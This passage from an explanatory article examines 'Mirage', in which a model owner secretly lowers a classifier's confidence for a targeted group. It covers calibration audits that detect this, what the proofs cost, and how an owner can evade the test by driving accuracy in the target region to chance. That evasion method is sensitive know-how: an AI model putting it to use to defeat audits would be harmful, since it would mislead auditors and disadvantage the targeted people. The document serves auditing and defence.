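None of this works if the reference dataset lacks the people the owner targeted. Rabanser and colleagues removed a growing share of these people from the reference data, and the manipulation became harder to detect on every dataset. When none were left, the models still looked slightly underconfident, probably because the lowered confidence spills over to similar cases outside the region.

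The Credit figures show that the evidence can quickly disappear when the reference dataset contains fewer targeted applicants. A bin containing only targeted applicants would have a gap of about 0.34. The actual gap was 0.114, so they probably made up about a third of the bin, with ordinary doubtful cases making up the rest. If the reference dataset had contained a fifth as many targeted applicants, the gap would have been about 0.03, right at the limit.

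An auditor who doesn't know the target can't simply test every possible group. The Credit target combined age, credit score and loan purpose. If an application has ten such features and the auditor divides each into five ranges, there are 15,000 groups defined by three features. Testing each group at the usual 5 percent significance level would produce about 750 false alarms even for a perfectly calibrated model.

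*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) replaces these thousands of tests with one. It checks whether any group has predicted probabilities that are off by more than a tolerance $\delta$, and it can ignore groups below a minimum size that the auditor sets beforehand. The auditor takes the following steps to look for probabilities that are too low.

1. Split the labelled cases into two parts. On the first, train several models to predict where the outcomes exceed the audited model's probabilities by more than $\delta$.
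2. Sort the second part by the predicted excess, largest first. Go down the list and keep a running total of each case's actual excess multiplied by its predicted excess.
3. Note the highest value the total reaches. If a poorly calibrated group exists and the models have found it, its members come early in the list and the total climbs steeply before it levels off or falls.
4. Simulate many sets of outcomes for a model that is off by exactly $\delta$ everywhere, and note the peak for each. If the real peak is higher than 95 percent of the simulated ones, conclude that such a group exists.

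The method uses the first part of the data only to decide where to look and takes its evidence from the second, so the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent no matter how many groups the models search. In an audit of a model that predicts deaths, the method was more than twice as likely as existing tests to detect a problem. Four of the six researchers worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

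The method should suit Mirage well. In the Credit experiment, the manipulated model's predictions about people in the target region were right far more often than its confidence implied. The helper models learn to find this kind of pattern if the auditor treats a correct prediction as the outcome and the model's confidence as the probability of that outcome. Rabanser and colleagues did not try this combination. It would require the company to reveal its model's individual predictions, which Confidential Guardian keeps secret. If the auditor can name the groups in advance, the company could instead keep separate secret totals for each group. This would probably add little computation, because most of the computation goes into proving the model's outputs.

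### Audits by group in practice

*On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to three leading skin cancer classifiers from a 2020 competition and found that the models often overestimated risk and were poorly calibrated on new data. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk but not whether the stated risks are accurate.

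One of the audit's two datasets recorded skin tone, on a scale from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), but it held only 603 images, with too few from types 4 to 6 to evaluate. Dominique and colleagues therefore restricted that part of the analysis to types 1 and 2. The audit provides no evidence about calibration for people with darker skin.

More flexible sampling could help auditors find these problems. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a test of whether a model performs well enough in every group above a minimum size. Unlike earlier methods, the test doesn't require the auditor to fix the sampling plan in advance. An auditor who sees early signs of trouble in one group can collect more cases from that group instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

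Theory suggests keeping the list of groups short. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the number of examples needed to build a model with a multicalibration error of at most $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^3$ if the list can grow as the required error shrinks. For ordinary calibration, or for a fixed list of groups, it grows only as $1/\epsilon^2$. At an error of 0.03, the two expressions are about 37,000 and 1,100, before constant factors. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a given model's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated model.

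A regulator could therefore name the groups that matter most and require companies to show calibration for each. No legal or industry standard seems to do this yet. Rabanser and colleagues advise auditors to follow industry rules on acceptable error where they exist, but don't name any.

### What the proofs cost

The computing resources Confidential Guardian needs depend mainly on the size of the model. Rabanser and colleagues ran both sides of the protocol on a laptop. They measured the resources used for the tabular models and estimated them for the image models. Multiplying their figures per case by the size of the reference dataset gives these totals.

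| Dataset | Time per case | Total time | Total data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.42 s | 1 hour | 25 GB |
| Adult | 0.73 s | 2 hours | 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 333 s | 18 days | 6 TB |
| CIFAR-100 | under 333 s | under 39 days | under 13 TB |

Several computers could share the work, or the auditor could use fewer cases. Checking 500 faces would take about two days, and about 115 of them would be the targeted white men. If the target were as rare as the willows, 500 images would include only about five examples of it.

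Newer methods make different trade-offs. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports an 85-kilobyte proof for ResNet-50, the type of network used on UTKFace, compared with the 1.27 gigabytes per face reported above. But creating the proof took 6,270 seconds on a large server. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey, reports that zkPyTorch needs 2.2 seconds per image for VGG-16, another image network. At that speed, the UTKFace audit would take about three hours.

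These proofs are still far from practical for language models. In *zkComposer* (2026), proving a 64-token response took 148 seconds on a machine with 192 processor cores, while the model generated the response in less than a tenth of a second. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them as a product, and concluded that the proofs still require research and development.

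The computation needed for the cryptographic proofs is no obstacle for a lender with a small tabular model. The proofs are needed only if the company won't let the auditor see the model. A regulator with the legal power to inspect it can run the same calibration test without them.

### What a failed test proves

A failed test shows that confidence and accuracy differ, but not why. The cause may be accidental, such as too little data on a rare group or a change in the population since training. Adversarial training, a security measure, also tends to make networks underconfident.

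The pattern of the gaps is better evidence than the verdict. Under Mirage, the gap is concentrated around one confidence level, and the people in that bin share characteristics that someone could have written into a rule. General underconfidence would spread over many bins and groups. But Confidential Guardian reveals only whether the model passed, so the auditor can't see this pattern or even tell whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. Revealing the gap in each bin after a failure would disclose a little more about the model but make the investigation much easier.

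Proving intent requires evidence of how the company trained the model. Rabanser suggests extending zero-knowledge proofs to the whole training process, which would certify the training objective and expose any special penalty for one group. Such proofs are currently feasible only for simple models. Until that changes, investigators need the company's training code and records.

A test can also flag uncertainty that a provider has induced to protect people. After Ashiq and colleagues protected 100 images in a CIFAR-100 network, its average confidence on them was about 0.31, but its top guess was right for 48 percent. That gap of 0.17 would fail any of the limits above. In the house-number network, average confidence on the protected images was about 0.39 and accuracy was 40 percent, so on average those images would pass. Both networks were changed for the same purpose, and the results differ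 only because the house-number network lost more accuracy on the protected images.

A fresh reference dataset is unlikely to contain the protected images. If it does, the provider could explain the gap by showing the auditor the list of protected people, but then one more party would know who they are.

### Low confidence that passes

An owner can evade the calibration test by making the model less accurate in the target region. When Rabanser and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to zero, the model's outputs in that region were almost uniform and its accuracy there fell to around chance. With two classes, its confidence was about 0.5 and it was right about half the time, so it was well calibrated there. The ECE rose by less than 0.015 on all five datasets compared with the honest models. Even in the targeted bin, the gap was only 0.025 on Credit and 0.024 on Adult, which is within a limit of 0.03.

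The targeted applicants would still end up in the slow review. Because the owner has destroyed the model's ability to classify them, its accuracy on them has fallen along with its confidence, so no comparison of the two can detect the manipulation.

Testing accuracy by group does detect it, because accuracy falls sharply in the target region. The lender could reply that these applicants are hard to predict. The auditor could check this by training a simple model on part of the reference dataset and testing it on the rest. If that model predicts the group's repayments correctly 90 percent of the time, the data contain information that the lender's model does not use, and the lender has to explain why.
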